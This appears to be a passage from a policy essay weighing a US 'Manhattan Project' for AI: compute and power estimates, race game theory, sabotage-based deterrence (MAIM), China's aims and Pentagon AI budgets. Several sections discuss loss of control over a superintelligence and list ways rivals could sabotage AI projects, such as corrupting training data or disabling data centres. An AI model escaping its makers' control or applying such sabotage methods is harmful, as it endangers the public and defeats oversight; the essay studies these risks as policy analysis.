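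The gain from merging may also shrink if the leading companies come to hold more of the world's compute. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. After five years, the two companies would have about 80%. Rivals can also already get chips from each other through the market. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.

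Berg and Ho's electricity figure needs a larger correction. They say 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 GW. They start from a server with eight H100s that draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and add 10% for cooling and other overheads. At that rate, 27 million H100s would need 37.9 GW. They then allow for newer chips that do the same work with less power, and list a utilisation of 0.4 among their assumptions.

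They appear to have multiplied the power by that 0.4. Without it, the average chip would have to be five times as efficient as an H100 to bring 37.9 GW down to 7.4 GW. That would take nearly five years at the 40% annual improvement they assume, which isn't plausible for a stock that includes chips already installed in 2025. With the 0.4, the average chip needs to be only twice as efficient, which takes about two years.

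This looks like a mistake. Utilisation here is the share of a chip's theoretical arithmetic that does useful training work. A chip at 40% utilisation still draws much of its power the rest of the time, while it moves data or waits for other chips. Removing the factor raises the requirement to 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 GW. Actual consumption would probably be somewhat lower, because servers don't run constantly at their rated maximum, but the site would need enough capacity for the peaks.

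The higher figure undermines Berg and Ho's conclusion that power would be a manageable problem. They note that developers plan to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. Expanding the planned site at Abilene to 18.5 GW would take about 10% of Texas's generating capacity, and doing the same at Homer City would take 29% of Pennsylvania's, compared with their estimates of 2% and 6%. At their price for gas plants, the cost would rise from $8 billion to $20 billion, which is still small beside $244 billion a year. Time would be a bigger obstacle than money, because plants above 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build.

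If the project could get only 8.8 GW, it could run fewer than half of the 27 million chips, and its training run would shrink to about 10²⁹ FLOP, still several thousand times GPT-4's total. The project could also split the run across several sites, an option Berg and Ho set aside because they wanted to test the hardest case for the power supply.

### What a government could still add

Electricity is therefore one of the more valuable things a government could provide. It could use its priority powers under the Defense Production Act to speed up orders for turbines and transformers. Officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Berg and Ho also assume that the act would let the project requisition electricity from neighbouring plants. The authority to requisition has lapsed, so the government would have to use its authority to allocate supplies, or ask Congress for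 a new law.

A government could also keep funding AI when investors pull back. SpaceX and three of the four companies in the table spent more cash than their operations generated in the third quarter of 2026, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that worries about AI spending helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 by more than $1 trillion in a day. A government could also give companies the help against spies that Aschenbrenner thought they would need. Chessen and Martell expect that models costing perhaps $100 billion to train by 2027 will become national assets that need protection from theft.

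None of this requires the state to own or combine the labs. The state could give private companies loans, help against spies and priority for turbines, as Kwon and Jensen's plan for the Army partly would. But competing labs are unlikely to pool their chips fully unless someone with legal authority makes them. The project would also gain its extra year of growth only once.

A state AI project would also depend on foreign factories in a way that the Manhattan Project did not. The Army built its own factories for bomb fuel on American soil, whereas factories in Taiwan make most advanced chips. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might prompt a national project but would also threaten Nvidia's ability to supply the hardware.

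### Secrets and copies

Secrecy would be harder to impose than it was in 1942. Martin and Halina think many people who call for a Manhattan Project in AI would be aghast if the government took experts from their jobs and shut them in a remote laboratory. Chessen and Martell add that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. They cite nuclear power, which lost public trust partly because people associated it with the bomb, even though by their count it has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years.

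An AGI project might not need a central site like Los Alamos. Levin and Maas suggest that a state could secretly support private companies and spread the work across many places, because computing needs less concentrated infrastructure than physics experiments. The labs have also become more secretive on their own. Since April 2026 they have been announcing that they are withholding research models as too dangerous to release, according to a September column in the Hindustan Times, *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* A data centre that draws several gigawatts is hard to hide, but its owner can still conceal what the chips are training.

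It is less clear whether secrecy would stop the technology from spreading. Chessen and Martell call the global diffusion of AI since 2017 irreversible. Companies also want to distribute their models widely to make money. According to the Hindustan Times column, people will soon be able to run an advanced Chinese model without $300,000 of hardware.

The comparison holds up better here than its critics suggest. Martin and Halina themselves point out that scientists published the basic nuclear physics before and after the war, while the government classified the engineering answers, such as how to separate uranium-235 and how to detonate plutonium. A state AI project could make a similar division, leaving the general methods public and keeping the newest techniques and weights secret. But a theft would give away more, because a model's weights are the finished product, while a country that stole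 a bomb design in 1945 saved some time but still had to build the factories.

### Who decides on use

Martin and Halina find one strong likeness between AI and the bomb. The people who build the technology may have little say in its use. In the Franck Report of 1945, scientists opposed using the bomb and foresaw both an arms race and the difficulty of international control, but they couldn't change the government's mind.

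In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with the position of people such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions. She thinks the comparison is a useful warning against leaving such decisions to one person, and notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first. But a launch order is a decision to do harm, while a company that releases a model is letting other people use it, most of them for ordinary purposes. Any harm comes later, from users the company may never identify.

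Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argues that the government started the bomb project, understood the science and controlled the technology afterwards, whereas with AI it is trying to gain some control after private companies have built the technology. The government's intervention over Fable 5 showed that officials can influence a model's release without building it, although they can't easily control what people do with it afterwards. A state-built model that never left government computers would avoid that problem, but it would leave decisions about its use largely to the president, who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons.

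## Would a race to build it make a country safer?

The case for racing to superintelligence has two premises. The first is that whichever country builds it first would gain a military advantage large enough to defeat even a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that if the United States holds back, a hostile state, in practice China, will build it instead. Since no government wants to be at a rival's mercy, the safest course would be to build it first.

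Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of this view, also argues that a comfortable lead would let a country be more cautious. It could give up part of its lead to do extra safety work just when AI was improving fastest, and could then press other countries to accept common safety rules. A country nearly level with its rival could do neither.

If the premises are true, this is a serious argument, because a government that held back would depend on a rival's goodwill to stay independent. But building the AI first makes a country safer only if the rival lets it finish and it can control what it has built.

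### War, control and democracy

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the premises for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them. They assume governments act rationally, understand what superintelligence would mean and care most about survival. They also point out that the advantage would have to come suddenly and defeat nuclear deterrence. If it came gradually, rivals would have time to catch up or intervene.

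If Beijing believed an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, a limited attack on data centres or chip factories might look less dangerous than waiting. China might not attack if it didn't grasp the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. China might also hold off if it thought it could win, but the race would then have to be so close that neither country had the comfortable lead Aschenbrenner envisions. To keep its lead, the United States would have to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model, which would give China more reason to attack.

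If the premises are true, losing control of the AI is also a greater danger. An AI that could defeat a great power's military would be the most dangerous technology for its makers to lose control of. The sudden leap in ability that produces a decisive advantage would also leave them the least time to check whether their methods of control still worked. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They argue only that anyone who believes AI would give a decisive advantage should think it more likely than other people do.

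Finally, the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Winning the race might therefore destroy the American democracy it was supposed to protect, especially if the project had to work quickly and in secret.

### Two games

Advocates of racing can accept all this and still say that a race is unavoidable. They are treating the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. In each cell of the tables below, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China.

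Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **US races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the trust dilemma are Katzke and Futerman's, but their printed table gives the 2 to the side that holds back, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. The version here follows their description and gives the 2 to the side that races alone. The prisoner's dilemma changes only that reward, from 2 to 12, a number chosen for illustration.

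That change determines whether mutual restraint can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. It therefore always races, and so does China. In the trust dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable once both sides expect it. A mutual race is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only one holding back.

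If *p* is the chance that China holds back in the second game, restraint is worth 10*p* to the United States and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If racing while China held back were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be at least one in two.

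The argument depends on how much leaders value winning alone. Katzke and Futerman think it is worth little because of the risks of war, loss of control and tyranny. A president who trusts the engineers and doubts that China would attack is playing the first game. Katzke and Futerman's own example shows how easily this could happen. A government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, will go ahead and build it. An agreement would prevent this only if it brought the second figure below the first.

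Researchers also disagree about whether inspectors could verify such an agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI because of the size of its data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work Katzke and Futerman draw on, are less hopeful about verification for AI in general. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they say that inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

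### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that doesn't trust its rival can also try to stop it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke rivals to try. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the company Scale AI.) They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

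The reasoning starts with the rival's position. If the project succeeds, its owner can dominate the rival, and if its owner loses control, everyone is in danger. The rival therefore wants to stop the project in either case, and has a ladder of ways to do so:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn how the project works.
2. Hackers or recruited insiders secretly spoil the training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. The finished model disappoints, and its makers may not know why.
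3. Open cyberattacks disable the cooling or the power supply.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres or power plants.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its project has little reason to start one. It could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, and hackers and insiders could still get in. They would prefer that both sides accept their vulnerability and manage it. Governments would state in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody mistakenly bombs a data centre that runs consumer chatbots.

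In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis tests the scheme against seven conditions for successful deterrence. His main objection is that the scheme has no line that a rival could see someone cross. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line, but AI takes over that work gradually, and by the time it is fully automated, there may be hardly any time left to react. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that states would struggle to observe each other's progress reliably.

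Abecassis also thinks sabotage would only cause delay. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a damaged model. The Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have. In the simulation exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotage each other, and both keep going. A rival would probably have to threaten something much worse than delay to deter a government that hopes to dominate the world. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can see.

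Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, thinks the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war. He also thinks the Cold War comparison is backwards, because nuclear deterrence worked when neither side could gain by striking first, whereas this scheme depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

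Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would be suspicious and tempted to attack even without an agreed escalation ladder, which at least lets them signal alarm before they launch missiles. They add that deterrence can work without a precise red line. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the US government has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. They also say that most projections have automated research taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

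Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about vague lines better than the one about delay. They accept that a determined state might carry on regardless, but argue that MAIM would still raise its costs and reveal its intentions. That may be true, but it is a smaller claim than the original prediction of a stalemate. The balance could also get worse with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects become resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile strikes will be left.

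None of this is very reassuring for a country planning to race. Sabotage could make the project fail, or delay it and reduce its lead. It might also leave the country with a powerful model that someone has tampered with.

### How much safety a lead can buy

Aschenbrenner's argument from caution depends on how much safety a given lead allows. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied this with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

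A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the team behind could overtake by cutting its own to just under 0.2. It would do so, because an almost 20% chance of success beats losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, where overtaking is pointless because the other team would have to take no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

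With enmity at 0.5, the same leader can keep its lead at a safety level of 0.6. The other team would have to drop its safety level to 0.3 to overtake, which would make overtaking worth 0.3. Staying behind is worth the same, because it gives the team a 0.6 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 40%, although the lead hasn't changed.

The model therefore partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a longer lead does increase safety. But he also assumes that a Chinese victory would be intolerable, which puts enmity close to 1, where a lead increases safety the least.

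The model is also relevant to merging the American labs. The table shows the risk from Armstrong and colleagues' formula, averaged over all possible leads, with each team's capability drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Chance of disaster | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

Having fewer teams lowers the risk, which favours a single national project. But two bitter enemies are as dangerous as five moderately hostile competitors, so if merging the labs turned a commercial contest into a national one and doubled the enmity, the benefit would be gone. These percentages show whether each change raises or lowers the risk, but they aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured how much speed a real lab gains by skipping precautions.

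Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a lead makes people safer only if the government that holds it uses it to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Aschenbrenner also seems to assume that China would let the United States reach superintelligence and then accept American terms, or that Washington could disarm China without unacceptable losses.

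### When a pause serves self-interest

The teams in that model can slow down but can't stop, and they never regard a disaster as worse than a rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both assumptions. Two states each choose whether to race or to pause until they can proceed safely. A state that wins by racing faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

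Take two equally capable states in a contest where the loser gets nothing. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely in the end. With fairly little uncertainty about the technology (0.1 on the model's scale), a state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to 82%. It does better to keep pausing if

0.5 ≥ 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

which is true once *C* reaches about 1.6. In other words, a joint moratorium serves each state's interest if the step down from defeat to catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as large as the step down from victory to defeat. The general condition is

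*C* ≥ *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−(1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*)) × *P* − 1

where *W* is the winner's advantage (from 0 to 1), *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85 here), *σ* is the uncertainty about the technology, and *P* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause.

A state will pause while its rival races only if *C* is at least about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9 the two states are in a trust dilemma, and below 1.6 they race. A lead makes agreement harder. If one state has a 73% chance of winning when both pause, the trailing state has more to gain from cutting corners and won't join a pause unless *C* is at least about 2.8.

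By these figures, a government would join a pause with an equal rival if it thought human extinction three times as bad as defeat, measuring both as losses compared with victory. If it thought them equally bad, its *C* would be zero and it would race. The states in Katzke and Futerman's game also regard the two as equally bad, but they can cooperate because restraint there means that nobody builds superintelligence. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause only postpones the contest, and someone still loses. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all may therefore be easier to keep than an agreement to wait.

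Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be damaging. They cite warnings from scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024. Since then Trump has revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

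### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues question the premise that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't. In October 2026 they found it "far from clear" that a race was under way. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, or public statements and behavior suggesting that China means to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. US policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

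Mazarr reports that by most accounts Chinese officials similarly expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model, and see long-term advantages in giving models away.

Some evidence points the other way. Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a company's plan, not the state's, but Beijing has a good deal of influence over Chinese companies. Public statements also can't rule out a secret programme, although a large one would be hard to hide for long. China's spending on military AI is a separate matter, since a country can buy many drones without trying to build superintelligence.

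On balance the evidence favours Rendall and colleagues, at least for now. It weakens the case for racing. It also weakens the prediction that China would attack or sabotage an American project, because a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously has no reason to go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They worry more that the United States, by racing, would persuade China to take superintelligence seriously and so make the premise of the race true.

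### The argument for speed

Sarah Kreps, in the collection that bears her name, defends faster development for a different reason. She thinks the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because governments have to guess what their rivals can do and may guess wrong. A faster and more open race would shorten that period and give both sides a clearer idea of what to expect. AGI might then help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

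Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same collection. He argues that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the value of openness. With two teams and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's capabilities, and 67% if both teams know both, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety to give up. Kreps writes about war by miscalculation and the model covers accidents, so both could be right. But Kreps argues for speed with openness, and a project modelled on the secret programme of 1942 would provide speed without openness.

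### Which premises matter, and which can be checked

James Fearon, another contributor, disputes the premise that AGI would give a country a decisive military advantage. He doubts that it could make a first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power reliable, or provide a perfect defence against retaliation. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If he is right, coming second would be harmful but survivable, and the case for racing would be much weaker. China would also have much less reason to start a war over an American project.

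But leaders would have to believe this. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a government may attack because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

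| Premise | What depends on it | Can anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage | The case for racing, and the predictions of war and sabotage | Not directly until it exists, though militaries can test narrower claims, such as whether AI can find submarines |
| China will build it if the United States doesn't | The case for racing | Partly, from data centres, chip purchases and official statements |
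| AI will improve very suddenly near the end | The decisive advantage, and the higher risk of losing control | Partly, by measuring how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Sabotage can stop a project | Deterrence by sabotage | Partly, by testing one's own defences, but the results will be secret |
| Catastrophe is much worse than defeat | A pause out of self-interest | No, this is a value judgement, though leaders can reveal their own |

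A government that is unsure about these premises has options between an all-out race and standing still. Katzke and Futerman note that the United States can try to keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. Mazarr recommends a similar approach, in which both countries promise not to attack each other's AI while the United States keeps investing so as not to fall far behind, improves its intelligence on foreign projects, and makes its power grids and computer networks harder to disrupt. The fear of being overtaken is a good reason for all of that spending, but it is a reason for a crash programme only if second place would be fatal, the premise Fearon disputes.

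## What have governments launched so far?

Since mid-2025, the US government has signed contracts with AI companies, given about three million military and civilian staff access to their chatbots, and asked Congress for more than $100 billion for military AI and drones. It has also started a civilian science programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. Other governments also fund military AI, but their total spending is harder to establish.

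In the Manhattan Project, the state chose the goal, paid the whole cost and took the whole output. A state that did the same for AI would be leading its development, rather than acting as a customer that only pays for access to a model a company would have built anyway.

### Commercial chatbots at the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* puts the combined maximum at $800 million and describes the products as "bespoke" AI systems. These sums cap what the Pentagon can order, so it may spend less.

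They are also small for the companies. OpenAI expected to spend 250 times as much on compute in 2026, and $200 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of March that year. DuPont's wartime plutonium plant had only one possible customer, whereas these companies can survive losing the Pentagon's business. Anthropic has had to do without that business because the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on military use, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

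Most Pentagon staff reach these models through GenAI.mil, a secure platform that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. It had a million unique users within two months (MeriTalk, *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In September more than two million people used it in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

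The September figure is the most useful of these, because a running total of users includes people who tried the platform once and never returned. Two-thirds of eligible staff used it in one week, which is a lot for a tool less than a year old, but the figure doesn't cover what they used it for. Early users told reporters that GenAI.mil was good for memos, slides and award packages, and some doubted that it could do much beyond office work. BGR quotes a defence official who called it "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

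Even buying finished products took time. The Pentagon announced in February that ChatGPT would join the platform. In September, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described the rollout of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to the whole workforce.

GenAI.mil began with sensitive but unclassified information. In May 2026 the Pentagon made further agreements to bring commercial AI onto its classified networks, the closed systems that hold secret information. By July seven companies had products running at the two classified levels of the Pentagon's data security scale: OpenAI, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Edwards also reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said the Pentagon still planned to move GenAI.mil itself to higher classification levels. Stanley's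 buying policy is "commercial-first".

The wartime Army also relied on companies, but it told them what to make, whereas the Pentagon is now adapting products that companies had already made for other customers. This arrangement predates the chatbots. Between 2018 and 2022 the Pentagon signed contracts worth an estimated $53 billion with large technology companies, according to *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House.

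### What the Pentagon has asked for

The US president requests money for defence, Congress appropriates it, the Pentagon obligates it by signing contracts, and the government then pays the bills. Headlines about military AI usually give the amount requested.

The latest request is for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began on 1 October 2026. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, called it the largest American investment ever in drone and counter-drone technology, as DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) relates. The table uses figures from the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). (The Pentagon now also calls itself the Department of War.)

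| Fiscal 2027 request, in billions of dollars | Total | Part that needs a separate bill |
|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command systems | 58.5 | 46.0 |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 54.0 | 39.2 |
| Defences against drones | 20.6 | 14.4 |
| All three | 133.1 | 99.6 |

If the budget lines don't overlap, the request is slightly larger than $122 billion, which is what the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would equal today. But the Manhattan figure covers one year, while much of the requested money would last for several. More than half of the requested money is for drones and defences against them, and human pilots control many of those drones.

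The AI line is mostly for hardware. Its largest item is a $46 billion "AI Arsenal" of computers. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) says the military has bought its AI chips piecemeal, in separate clusters that are inefficient and too expensive to sustain. It proposes a mostly government-owned network, with regional computing centres at home and abroad, a "strategic training core", and portable units in containers for use in the field. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

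The AI Arsenal is new. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found no money under that heading in fiscal 2025 or 2026. Its reported size varies by document. Defence Blog's $4.2 billion comes from the Pentagon's list of planned purchases, while DefenseScoop found close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the data centres to house them. Both are presumably part of the department's own total of $46 billion.

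Software gets much less. The Pentagon wants $6.8 billion to build AI into its equipment and office systems, $2.2 billion for AI research, and $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, which help commanders find targets and share them between the services. These three requests total about $11 billion. The Pentagon also wants $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for projects meant to show how fast it can adopt AI.

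The drone money has a similar pattern. A programme called Drone Dominance accounts for $53.6 billion of it:

| Drone Dominance | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned aircraft, vessels and vehicles | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones, at more than 250 sites | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy (getting machines to work together) | 4.5 |
| Training, exercises and upkeep | 4.3 |

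Collaborative autonomy, the part closest to AI software, gets about 8% of the $53.6 billion. Most of the money goes to machines, interceptors and logistics, so the full figure overstates spending on AI.

The money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which took over from Replicator, a Biden-era scheme to buy thousands of cheap drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and that the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for it in 2027, about 240 times as much. Hurst describes it as a "pathfinder" that tests companies' products and gives them feedback, while the armed services run many of the programmes themselves.

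That pace of growth resembles the Manhattan Project's in 1942, but Groves committed enormous sums to a few factories, all for one weapon. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters with Hurst, said that drone technology now changes within weeks, so the Pentagon doesn't want to settle on one design and buy it forever.

The Pentagon's labels are not entirely consistent. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a Department of War slide deck, lists the $20.6 billion under "other" autonomous systems rather than defences against drones. The Overview Book's version is easier to reconcile with what officials said, because it leaves $21 billion outside Drone Dominance (54.0 + 20.6 − 53.6), the figure Hurst gave reporters.

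The Pentagon would also become a bigger investor. It requested $20.2 billion to support loans to makers of critical technology, and $1 billion for a fund that could invest in AI hardware and many other things. Both fall in the middle of Cheng and Katzke's range, between ordinary contracts and state ownership.

### What Congress has agreed to

The regular spending bills include far less money. MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for the task force that leads counter-drone work. Senate appropriators proposed more in their November draft, with an extra $3 billion for DAWG and an extra $2 billion for the task force, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

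The committees haven't necessarily rejected the rest, because the Pentagon asked for most of it in a separate $350 billion reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes that most bills need in practice. Hurst said reconciliation money gives the Pentagon more time to sign contracts, which suits technology that changes quickly.

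The House committee called the approach "risky and uncoordinated". Breaking Defense warned in April that the midterm elections could end the bill's chances, and Mitch McConnell, a senior Republican on the Senate committee, said in June that it was safe to conclude there would be no such bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Unveil $1.07 Trillion FY '27 Defense Bill*. President Trump has urged Republicans to pass the bill immediately, but the Democrats' victory in November has made that even less likely.

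Without that bill, the request for AI and command systems falls from $58.5 billion to $12.5 billion, and the AI Arsenal disappears unless Congress funds it some other way. The request for autonomous systems falls from $54 billion to $14.8 billion, only about a tenth more than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought the year before, if officials defined the category the same way both times. The request for defences against drones would still double, from $3.1 billion to $6.2 billion.

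Appropriated money can also sit unused. In 2025, Congress gave the Pentagon about $153 billion through an earlier reconciliation law. The Senate Appropriations Committee complains that almost a year later the department had obligated only half of it, a slower pace than for ordinary appropriations. That figure covers all of defence, so AI projects may have moved faster or slower than average.

Groves had less trouble of this kind because most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The present system is much slower, but it lets legislators question a plan before they fund it.

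### A new command and a 120-day study

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced six initiatives in a speech at Quantico, Virginia. One is an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will develop the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the services. *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the command should start work in late 2027. An internal memo of 30 November has since set a target of 1 October 2027.

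The command could give military autonomy a single responsible organisation across all the services, which it has lacked. In that limited respect it resembles the Manhattan Engineer District, but the district existed to produce a weapon, while the command is mainly about learning to fight with machines that companies supply.

Project Meridian, the study led by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, is part of the same package. Stanciuc says the findings are due by 28 January 2027, in a public report with a classified annex. They will cover every place where the United States might fight, from underground to the space between the Earth and the Moon. Hegseth's memo lists AI, autonomy, robotics, directed energy and biotechnology as the fields that will change war. The directors are supposed to identify the weapons troops will need and propose how to start developing, testing and fielding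 them.

Meridian is closer to the advisory committees of 1939–1941 than to the Manhattan Project itself, though those committees had one possible weapon to assess. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, will commission the work through a partner organisation not named in the memo. The Pentagon is asking Musk and Luckey what it should buy, although it already buys from Musk's company SpaceX and from Anduril, the weapons company Luckey co-founded.

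### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the programme most explicitly linked to the Manhattan Project, is civilian. Trump launched it in November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge, aiming to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The department also runs the laboratory at Los Alamos, so the link is partly institutional.

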